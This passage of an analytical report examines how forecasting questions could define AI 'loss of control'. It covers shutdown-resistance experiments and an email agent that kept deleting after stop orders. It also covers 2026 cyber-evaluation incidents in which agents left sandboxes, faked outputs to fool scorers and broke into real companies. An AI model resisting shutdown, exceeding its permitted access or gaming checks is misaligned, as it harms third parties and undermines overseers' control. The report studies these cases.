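Researchers disagree about how literally to read the Code's one-sentence definition of loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues cite EU law as an example of applying the term to temporary deviations from intended behaviour. Stix and colleagues concede that the words could cover the deleted database and the unwanted purchase, but doubt that the drafters intended this. They point out that the Code describes systemic risks, including loss of control, as having a "significant impact on the Union market" and being able to spread at scale. Their reading fits the Code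 as a whole better, but a resolver who had only the definition would have no reason to adopt that reading.

The Code also has a different purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. It sets out which risks developers should assess, and including too many does little harm when the result is some extra assessment.

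The broadest wording comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of several kinds of AI incident, including a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines that term in seven clauses, and an AI system has to meet only one of them.

| What the AI system does | Could it happen without a divergent goal? |
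|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | Yes. A typo or broken sensor is enough. |
| Deviates from rules that its designers or operators set | Yes |
| Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | Yes. A faulty update could overwrite a limit. |
| Operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended | Yes |
| Pursues goals different from those intended | No |
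| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Arguable. "Subverts" suggests intent, but a crash could disable a monitor. |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way harmful to humanity | Yes |

None of the clauses requires deception. If a resolver accepted that Knight's router was an AI system, Power Peg, the old function that caused Knight's loss, would meet the fourth clause because it traded far beyond what anyone at Knight intended. It is less clear whether the case would meet the first clause, since the router followed its programming but exceeded its customers' instructions.

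Even the warehouse program with the cancelled pallet order could meet the first clause, although it gets a NO under both the malfunction and defiance criteria. Only the final clause mentions harm. If "harmful to humanity" applies to that clause alone, the other six require no damage. If it applies to the whole list, hardly any event to date would count. The first reading fits the grammar better, so a question that copied the bill's definition would probably resolve YES almost immediately.

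California's Senate Bill 53, which is already law, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. Carlucci and colleagues write that it also requires these developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. In their view, neither this law nor the EU Code defines the term fully enough to guide consistent oversight. A forecasting question could still resolve on whether a developer reports such an incident under the law, which would be easy to check if the reports became public. Forecasters would then have to predict what companies report as well as what their systems do.

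### Loss of control in aviation

Aviation authorities have used "loss of control" for much longer, to mean that an aircraft deviates from its intended flightpath. Stix and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration and a taxonomy from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, among others, for this meaning. For drones, it can mean that the remote pilot cannot command the aircraft.

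Both descriptions define loss of control by what happened to the aircraft, whatever the cause. Under the first, a plane that departs from its flightpath after a pilot's mistake or a software fault has suffered a loss of control, and nobody has to show intent. This favours the malfunction criterion, because investigators can use the term before they know what caused an event.

Other industries also use "loss of control" without requiring a machine to have a goal. For carmakers it can mean a car leaving the path its driver intended, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues found these meanings too varied to give AI policymakers a usable definition. They also observed that other sectors have not had to deal with systems that might themselves cause the loss of control.

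That difference limits the comparison with aviation. When a plane leaves its flightpath, the crew can try to correct it without worrying that it will anticipate their next move. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless see a common pattern in accidents involving aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, in which complex systems behaved in ways their operators could not intervene to control in real time. Knight's 45 minutes fit that pattern too. A more practical difference is that a flight has an intended path to compare with the actual one, while people often leave much of what they want unstated when they instruct an AI agent.

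### Definitions against the two criteria

The table shows how each definition applies to the chlorine overdose and the payroll agent, the two examples that the malfunction and defiance criteria classify differently. We assume that each definition covers both types of system, and that the chlorine accident was harmful enough and hard enough to recover from to meet any threshold.

| Definition | Chlorine overdose | Payroll agent | Closest criterion |
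|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Counts | Counts if the payroll ban was a safety constraint | Malfunction, without the need for damage |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Counts | Doesn't count | Malfunction |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Malfunction, but much broader |
| Stix and colleagues | Counts | Doesn't count (Deviation) | Malfunction, with a threshold of about $1.4 billion |
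| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with its three factors | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Defiance, if recovery is extremely costly or impossible; also covers an AI told to undermine control |
| Gruetzemacher | Unclear, as the cause may not be systemic | Doesn't count | A mixture of both, if recovery is extremely costly or impossible |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Counts | Doesn't count, but may be a warning sign | Malfunction |
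| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Counts | Counts | Either is enough |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Counts | Counts | Broader than both |

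## How can anyone tell a malfunction from the pursuit of a goal?

A resolver who applies the defiance criterion has to find out why a system acted as it did. This is sometimes fairly easy, even when the system seemed to be resisting the people in charge of it.

### Two machines that overrode people

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed after six minutes in March 2019. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the deaths as 189 and 157. In both crashes, a single sensor sent MCAS faulty data about the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. MCAS then forced the plane into repeated dives until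 the pilots could no longer pull out, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

Boeing had programmed MCAS to lower the nose when the sensor reported a steep angle, and had not programmed it to treat a pull on the control column as an order to stop. MCAS therefore wasn't disobeying anyone, and the answer under the defiance criterion is NO, although from the cockpit this must have looked like a struggle with a machine that wanted to descend. MCAS arguably did have a goal in the modest sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the word, since it worked to correct an angle that it registered as too steep.

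The Lion Air crash would count as a YES under the malfunction criterion if the question covers any automated system and treats ignorance as inability. Indonesian investigators described a "system malfunction" that led to events the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed. Following US government guidance, it had also assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. A resolver who relied on that assumption could rule that the crew had time to act, but not if they judged the crew by what it knew, as with Knight's staff.

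A much smaller case from February 2026 has a less certain cause. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an agent called OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini, to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent began emptying the inbox anyway, and continued after she had twice ordered it to stop, in different words. Yue posted on X on 23 February that she couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). She shut down the processes by hand once she got there.

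Accounts differ on the damage. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" Yue's emails.

Yue thought the size of the inbox might have caused the problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent compresses earlier text when it runs out of room, which is called context compaction. According to Çıtak, the compression dropped the instruction to wait. Yue wasn't sure this fully explained what happened. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but said she might have missed something and hadn't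 figured that part out yet.

A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after two later orders to stop. Perhaps the software didn't pass new messages to the model during a batch of deletions. The agent would then resemble the delivery robot whose radio had died. If the model did receive the orders and carried on to finish clearing the inbox, it meets the defiance criterion. Logs of what reached the model, and when, could show which happened.

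Labels and apologies can't show whether an agent malfunctioned or pursued a goal. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated text, combines both readings by stating that the agent "malfunctioned by ignoring a critical safety rule". The agent apologised to Yue and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but a language model could easily produce the same apology in either case.

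### A test for having a goal

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of attributing goals that he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it were pursuing a goal, and keeps doing so if this helps make sense of its behaviour. This is a problem for a resolver because the stance often helps with very simple machines. A pilot who thought of MCAS as "wanting" the nose down would have predicted the next dive correctly.

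Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. (Elsewhere in this report, "agent" means only a tool-using AI system.) A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe fails, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

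They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left gives it the 70% chance instead. A mouse that learns about the change and starts heading left is evidently after the cheese, while a clockwork mouse would keep heading right.

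MCAS behaves like the clockwork mouse. If an engineer had rewired the plane so that MCAS's command raised the nose, MCAS would have kept sending the same command. The crashes were close to a test of this, because pushing the nose down didn't correct the faulty reading and MCAS pushed it down again. Boeing did adapt, saying after the Lion Air report that a redesigned MCAS would compare the readings of both sensors, according to World of Aviation. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

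Kenton and colleagues say that a model trained by reinforcement learning generally won't be an agent under their test once training ends, because it no longer adapts. Knight's imaginary trading model might fail the test once deployed, even if training had taught it to overtrade for a higher score. A question writer who borrows the test should say whether a change of behaviour after retraining counts as adapting. Agents built on language models are easier to test, because they read the result of each step and can use it to choose the next one.

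The payroll agent granted itself forbidden access to finish a report sooner. To test whether it was pursuing that goal, engineers could rerun it with the salary figures already in its folder. If it now leaves payroll alone, it had been seeking access for the sake of the report. If it takes the access anyway, they should look for a bug or a different goal. This test would be more informative than blocking the agent's first route to the payroll system and seeing whether it tries another. Trying another route is some evidence of a goal, but a download program with a list of backup servers also does that when its first server fails.

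Even a clear result from this experiment shows only that the agent had the goal. To show defiance, the engineers must also show that the agent received the order to leave payroll alone and still had it when it acted. The agent that Yue told to wait may no longer have had that instruction when it acted.

### The shutdown experiments

The best-known attempt to catch models disobeying an order to shut down is a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it as the most comprehensive so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers recorded resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's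 Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Those rates come from runs in which nobody had told the models to accept a shutdown, so the models weren't disobeying an order. When Palisade added such an instruction to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that Grok 4 should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, the rate fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when Palisade told Grok 4 that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

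Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, responded to Palisade's early results. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times per condition. They used a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even harmless steps such as submitting answers early. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without an instruction to accept shutdown and in 84% with one. In every non-compliant run with the instruction, its written reasoning referred to a need to finish the task or save its progress.

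They then told the model that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else, and explained how to comply. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. In a control experiment, the researchers removed these clarifications but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run.

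BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication that one participant in an AI safety course completed in a week. It used Palisade's code and measure, with 100 runs of o4-mini per condition. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, compared with the 23.4% Palisade found for the same model. It resisted in none of the runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

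| Experiment | Resistance with no order to accept shutdown | With an order | With an order that has explicit priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (stricter measure) | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| BlueDot, o4-mini | Not run | About 15% | 0% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiments point to accidents caused by ambiguous instructions and give little evidence of models pursuing their own agenda. Their results weaken the case for a survival drive, although they tested the threat of being wiped only alongside the clarified instructions. The threat didn't outweigh a clear order, but it might still increase resistance to a vaguer one.

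The defiance criterion, however, doesn't depend on which goal a system was pursuing. A model that disobeys a shutdown order to finish a maths quiz meets it just as fully as one that disobeys to save itself. In the control experiment, resistance disappeared when shutdown no longer interfered with the quiz. This supports the quiz explanation, since the test in *Discovering Agents* would predict that result for a system whose goal was to finish.

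Ambiguity matters more to the other half of the criterion, "against its instructions". Gemini's user had asked it both to complete the problems and to accept a shutdown that would keep it from finishing them. It couldn't do both, so a forecasting question's rules need to state which instruction takes precedence. Grok 4's 67% is harder to excuse, because Palisade had told it which instruction took precedence.

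A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that clear instructions had only hidden the important behaviour. The commenter thought the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown helps with their task, but for now give more weight to explicit orders. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut, and longer training on difficult tasks may strengthen this kind of reasoning. A reply distinguished avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation instilled by training. The experiments can't separate these two explanations, but a resolver doesn't need to know which is correct to settle a forecasting question.

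Forecasters should take more reassurance from the zeros on some questions than on others. A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, and a single failure is enough to resolve a question about whether an event ever happens. But Thorstad points out that Palisade tested only a single task, with no serious harm at stake, and that its results for most of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

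### Apes, desserts and control conditions

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on AI scheming. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of real language. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every sign made by his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

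They argue that scheming research has similar weaknesses: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. For example, a study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such moves could also just be bad play.

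Their best example concerns the shutdown experiments. If someone tells a model to recommend dessert A but adds that dessert B is better, it may waver between them. Summerfield and colleagues consider this formally equivalent to wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would present the dessert case as a threat to humanity. The comparison is fair for experiments with conflicting instructions. It works less well for Grok 4 after Palisade had ranked the instructions, because a model that keeps recommending B after a clear order to recommend A is no longer just wavering.

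Other researchers at the same institute have since tried to add the missing controls. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how often 23 models did things people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They independently varied 12 features of the situation across 11 simulated workplaces and more than 600,000 runs. Six features, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and its employer's, were "strategic", meaning that they changed what the model stood to gain or lose. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave.

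They argue that we can learn more from changes in how often a behaviour occurs than from the rate itself. A model that resists shutdown in a carefully built scenario may tend towards self-preservation, or it may be so easy to manipulate that the right scenario could produce any behaviour. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else fixed helps to distinguish between these explanations.

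The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic features explained about half of the variation in behaviour. Adding either a stated goal or a goal conflict multiplied the rate of disapproved behaviour by roughly 1.5. The institute reads this as partial evidence of real misalignment, but cautions that the share explained by strategic features depends on which features the researchers chose. It also can't say why a goal conflict has this effect. Models may act in service of their goals, or the conflict may just draw their attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

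*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test in which a model judges whether to replace one piece of software with another. Only the model's role changes between runs, from the software already in use to the proposed replacement. The model counts as biased towards self-preservation if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement. Even so, a bias in questionnaire answers does not show what motivated an act. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which measures how often a small model chooses to keep running in invented scenarios, makes this caveat about its own results.

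In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score models separately on "misaligned motive", capability to do harm, and evading monitoring. The motive score combines curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). They multiply the three scores, so a model with a bad motive but little capability gets a low overall score. Across 13 models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases.

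Separating motive from capability is useful because a capable model isn't necessarily defiant. But the motive score measures behaviour in tests, and the motive has to be inferred from it. The simulated failures also don't all involve defiance. In one published example, the model had standing instructions to keep a hidden copy of malware that the user wanted deleted, so it was following one instruction against another. A high score would make defiance more plausible in a disputed case, but it couldn't show what caused that event.

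### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can sometimes show a resolver the cause of an action, but it can also leave out what actually influenced the model. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models' reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases.

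*Model Incrimination* recommends using a model's written reasoning to form explanations, then testing them by changing the environment. Since nobody has direct access to the true reason for a model's action, the paper looks for agreement between independent experiments. It found that the model Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because of a disposition towards less effort. But it couldn't confidently rule out that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, and whether the model believed this is close to what a resolver would want to know.

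Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that?* shows that a model's stated reasons can differ from its actual ones. They asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to make a company's pitch to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding concerns to the pitch. Removing the ethical content from the files cut this to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change, although ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often. A model that adds such warnings for ethical reasons is arguably defying its instructions in pursuit of a goal, so a defiance criterion with no damage threshold could count this as loss of control.

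Written reasoning may also become less informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*). Monitorability means how much the reasoning reveals about the model's misbehaviour, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026).

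OpenAI qualified the warning by noting that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which it had told the model to do so. It had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. But the decrease in monitorability also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, so a resolver should put less weight on innocent-looking reasoning from Astra than from earlier models.

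Models' reasoning could become harder to read before a long-running question closes. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more processing internally before writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main fear was that other companies might follow this precedent and extend the technique until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. The answer to a question that closes in 2030 therefore shouldn't depend on being able to read that reasoning.

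### Evidence a resolver could use, from strongest to weakest

1. **A fault that investigators have traced.** Knight's misplaced counter and the 737 MAX's faulty sensor each explain the machine's behaviour without any defiance. Evidence like this can justify a confident NO under the defiance criterion, but investigators will often be unable to find it for a learned model.

2. **Controlled reruns of the same system.** Investigators restore the situation, change one feature at a time, and check whether the disobedience disappears when it no longer serves the suspected goal. This is the best evidence for a YES, especially if different experiments agree. It requires the original model and a full record of what it had received, which usually means that the developer has to cooperate.

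3. **Complete logs of instructions and actions.** These can show whether an order reached the model, whether it was still there when the model acted, and whether the system kept finding new routes to the same end. They can rule out a lost message, but they leave more room for argument about the goal than reruns do.

4. **Reasoning that the model wrote at the time.** A plain statement that it is ignoring an order to finish its task supports a YES, particularly if the logs agree. The absence of such a statement is weak support for a NO.

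5. **Tests of the same model in other situations.** Shutdown experiments and motive scores indicate how plausible defiance is, but they can't establish the cause of a specific event.

6. **Explanations after the event.** An agent's apology, or a headline that calls it "rogue", should carry almost no weight. An operator's own account is better, but Yue's shows that even an expert who watched the failure happen may not know its cause.

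## Which criterion do the AI agent incidents of 2026 meet?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed one case on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July. In late July the UK AI Security Institute also recorded agents acting without permission on the live internet. All of these incidents happened during cyber evaluations, where testers ask an agent to break into a practice target to measure how well it can hack.

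Cyber evaluations are hard for a resolver to judge. The agent has orders to attack something, so an attack isn't disobedience in itself, and developers often switch off safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

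The best account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

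This was impossible for many of the tasks, because the flaw gave no route to the flag. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave notes for each other in a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They had also found a way onto the internet through it.

On 10 July, an agent came across login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The credentials were already exposed online. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on the company and were inside its systems from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

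OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as Wijk and colleagues. According to the report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and copied credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI does not estimate the damage in dollars. This evidence would not support a YES on a question that required deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, so the rulings below assume that the question has no damage threshold.

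### Disobedience in pursuit of a passing score

The break-in meets the defiance criterion more clearly than any other case so far. An instruction ruled out the attack, and the agents' reasoning shows that they understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

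Early coverage suggested that the incident did not meet the defiance criterion. On 29 July, Fortune reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not what they had written to themselves beforehand. A resolver ruling at the end of July could reasonably have said NO, so a question that uses the defiance criterion should leave time for an investigation after it closes.

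The agents were trying to get a passing score, but accounts differ on how attacking Hugging Face would help. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. A resolver doesn't have to choose between these accounts, because in both the agents broke a rule in order to pass.

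Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained the wrong way, so they didn't rely on this method. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so any of the agents could have submitted the calculated flag and passed. Attacking Hugging Face therefore didn't serve their goal. A rule that requires disobedience to "serve a goal" would exclude this case if read literally. The rule should refer to what the system expected its action to achieve.

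The pattern of participation also points to the goal. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is weaker evidence than a controlled rerun, because nobody varied the tasks while holding everything else fixed. Agents with unsolvable tasks also tended to run longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

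Unlike a model that had to choose between finishing a quiz and obeying a shutdown order, an agent with an impossible task could honestly report that it had failed. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering. None of them tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

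An agent that follows another agent's orders is still disobeying its user if the user has ruled the action out. In these incidents, some agents acted as coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments, and 25 of the 100 agents in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate when it gave them a tool for doing so. Question writers can prevent disputes over whether such agents were following orders by specifying that only instructions from the developer or user count.

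The evidence has weaknesses too. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that the agents had faked, although the fakes they found were small tests meant to help fool the scorer. They couldn't rerun the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Still, the evidence is enough for a YES, because the agents stated their reasons repeatedly, in many separate transcripts, and their actions matched those reasons.

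OpenAI later built a test of how often models compromise systems outside their task, and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Better instructions might have prevented the attack, but the ruling stands because the agents disobeyed the instructions they were given.

### Could OpenAI have halted it in time?

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The dates below come from its report.

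| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that they don't need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the package service. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
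| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the break-in because nobody there knew it was happening. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face, which was not the operator, shut out the rest on 13 July. It didn't yet know whose agent it was dealing with, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

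OpenAI had a working off switch, and on 19 July staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. Under the malfunction criterion, the question therefore resolves YES only if ignorance counts as inability, as with Knight Capital.

The warnings complicate this, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June is the most damaging, because staff investigated it and decided to let the run continue. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The answer is NO if the standard is what a well-run company could have done, but YES if it is what OpenAI's staff could have done between 11 and 13 July with what they knew. The second standard seemed better for Knight and gives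 a reasonable result here, but the next case shows its main drawback.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

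Anthropic had asked the models to find a flag on another machine. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look. But the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests.

The three incidents involved three different models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website. In four runs it couldn't reach the practice target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it didn't stop.
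- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
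- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Nobody tried to halt any of these runs. The earliest took place in April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. The registry's automatic security systems removed the malicious package.

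If ignorance counts as inability, all three incidents resolve YES under the malfunction criterion, even the one in which the model stopped by itself, because it had already broken in. This is hard to accept because Anthropic's staff, unlike Knight's, weren't watching, and the company admits that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. If a resolver judges operators only by what they knew, every harmful accident at a company that never reads its logs will count as loss of control, since the company will never know in time to stop it.

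One solution is to require that the damage continued after the operator noticed it. Knight's loss would still count, but Anthropic's incidents would not. Neither would the attack on Hugging Face, which ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. However, the rule would also exclude Wiener's bottle factory and any disaster that was over before anybody knew it had started. A question writer who worries most about fast or hidden failures should keep the broader rule and accept that it will count some cases of poor supervision.

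### When the practice target turns out to be real

Opus 4.7 had an order to attack, a false assurance that nothing was real, and no instruction about what to do if the assurance proved wrong. It was in a similar position to a demolition crew whose client has told them a building is empty, but who hear voices inside once they start work. If the crew carry on, they are following their order but doing something the client obviously never wanted.

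Under the defiance criterion as worded, the answer is NO for all three models, because none of them had been told not to do what it did. Anthropic's own reason for thinking the models weren't at fault is that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own", but the defiance criterion doesn't require such a goal. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, and they still disobeyed. The two cases differ in that OpenAI had told its agents which route to take, while Anthropic had left the method open.

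The ruling on Opus 4.7 changes to YES if the question counts actions "against what its users intended", the wording that would also cover the sorcerer's apprentice. Nobody at Anthropic intended an attack on a real company, and Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real. But the same wording could cover Mythos 5, which thought it was attacking a simulation. A question writer can exclude honest mistakes by requiring that the system recognised its users wouldn't want the action. Mythos 5 would then be a difficult case, because it recognised the danger but dismissed it on weak evidence.

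Anthropic's explanation of Opus 4.7's behaviour is also incomplete. Anthropic says that models which recognised a system as real kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it mentions this reasoning in only two of the four runs it describes. The two unexplained runs are the most important for a resolver. Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place, so those runs could be defiance if a question treats that training as a standing instruction not to attack real companies.

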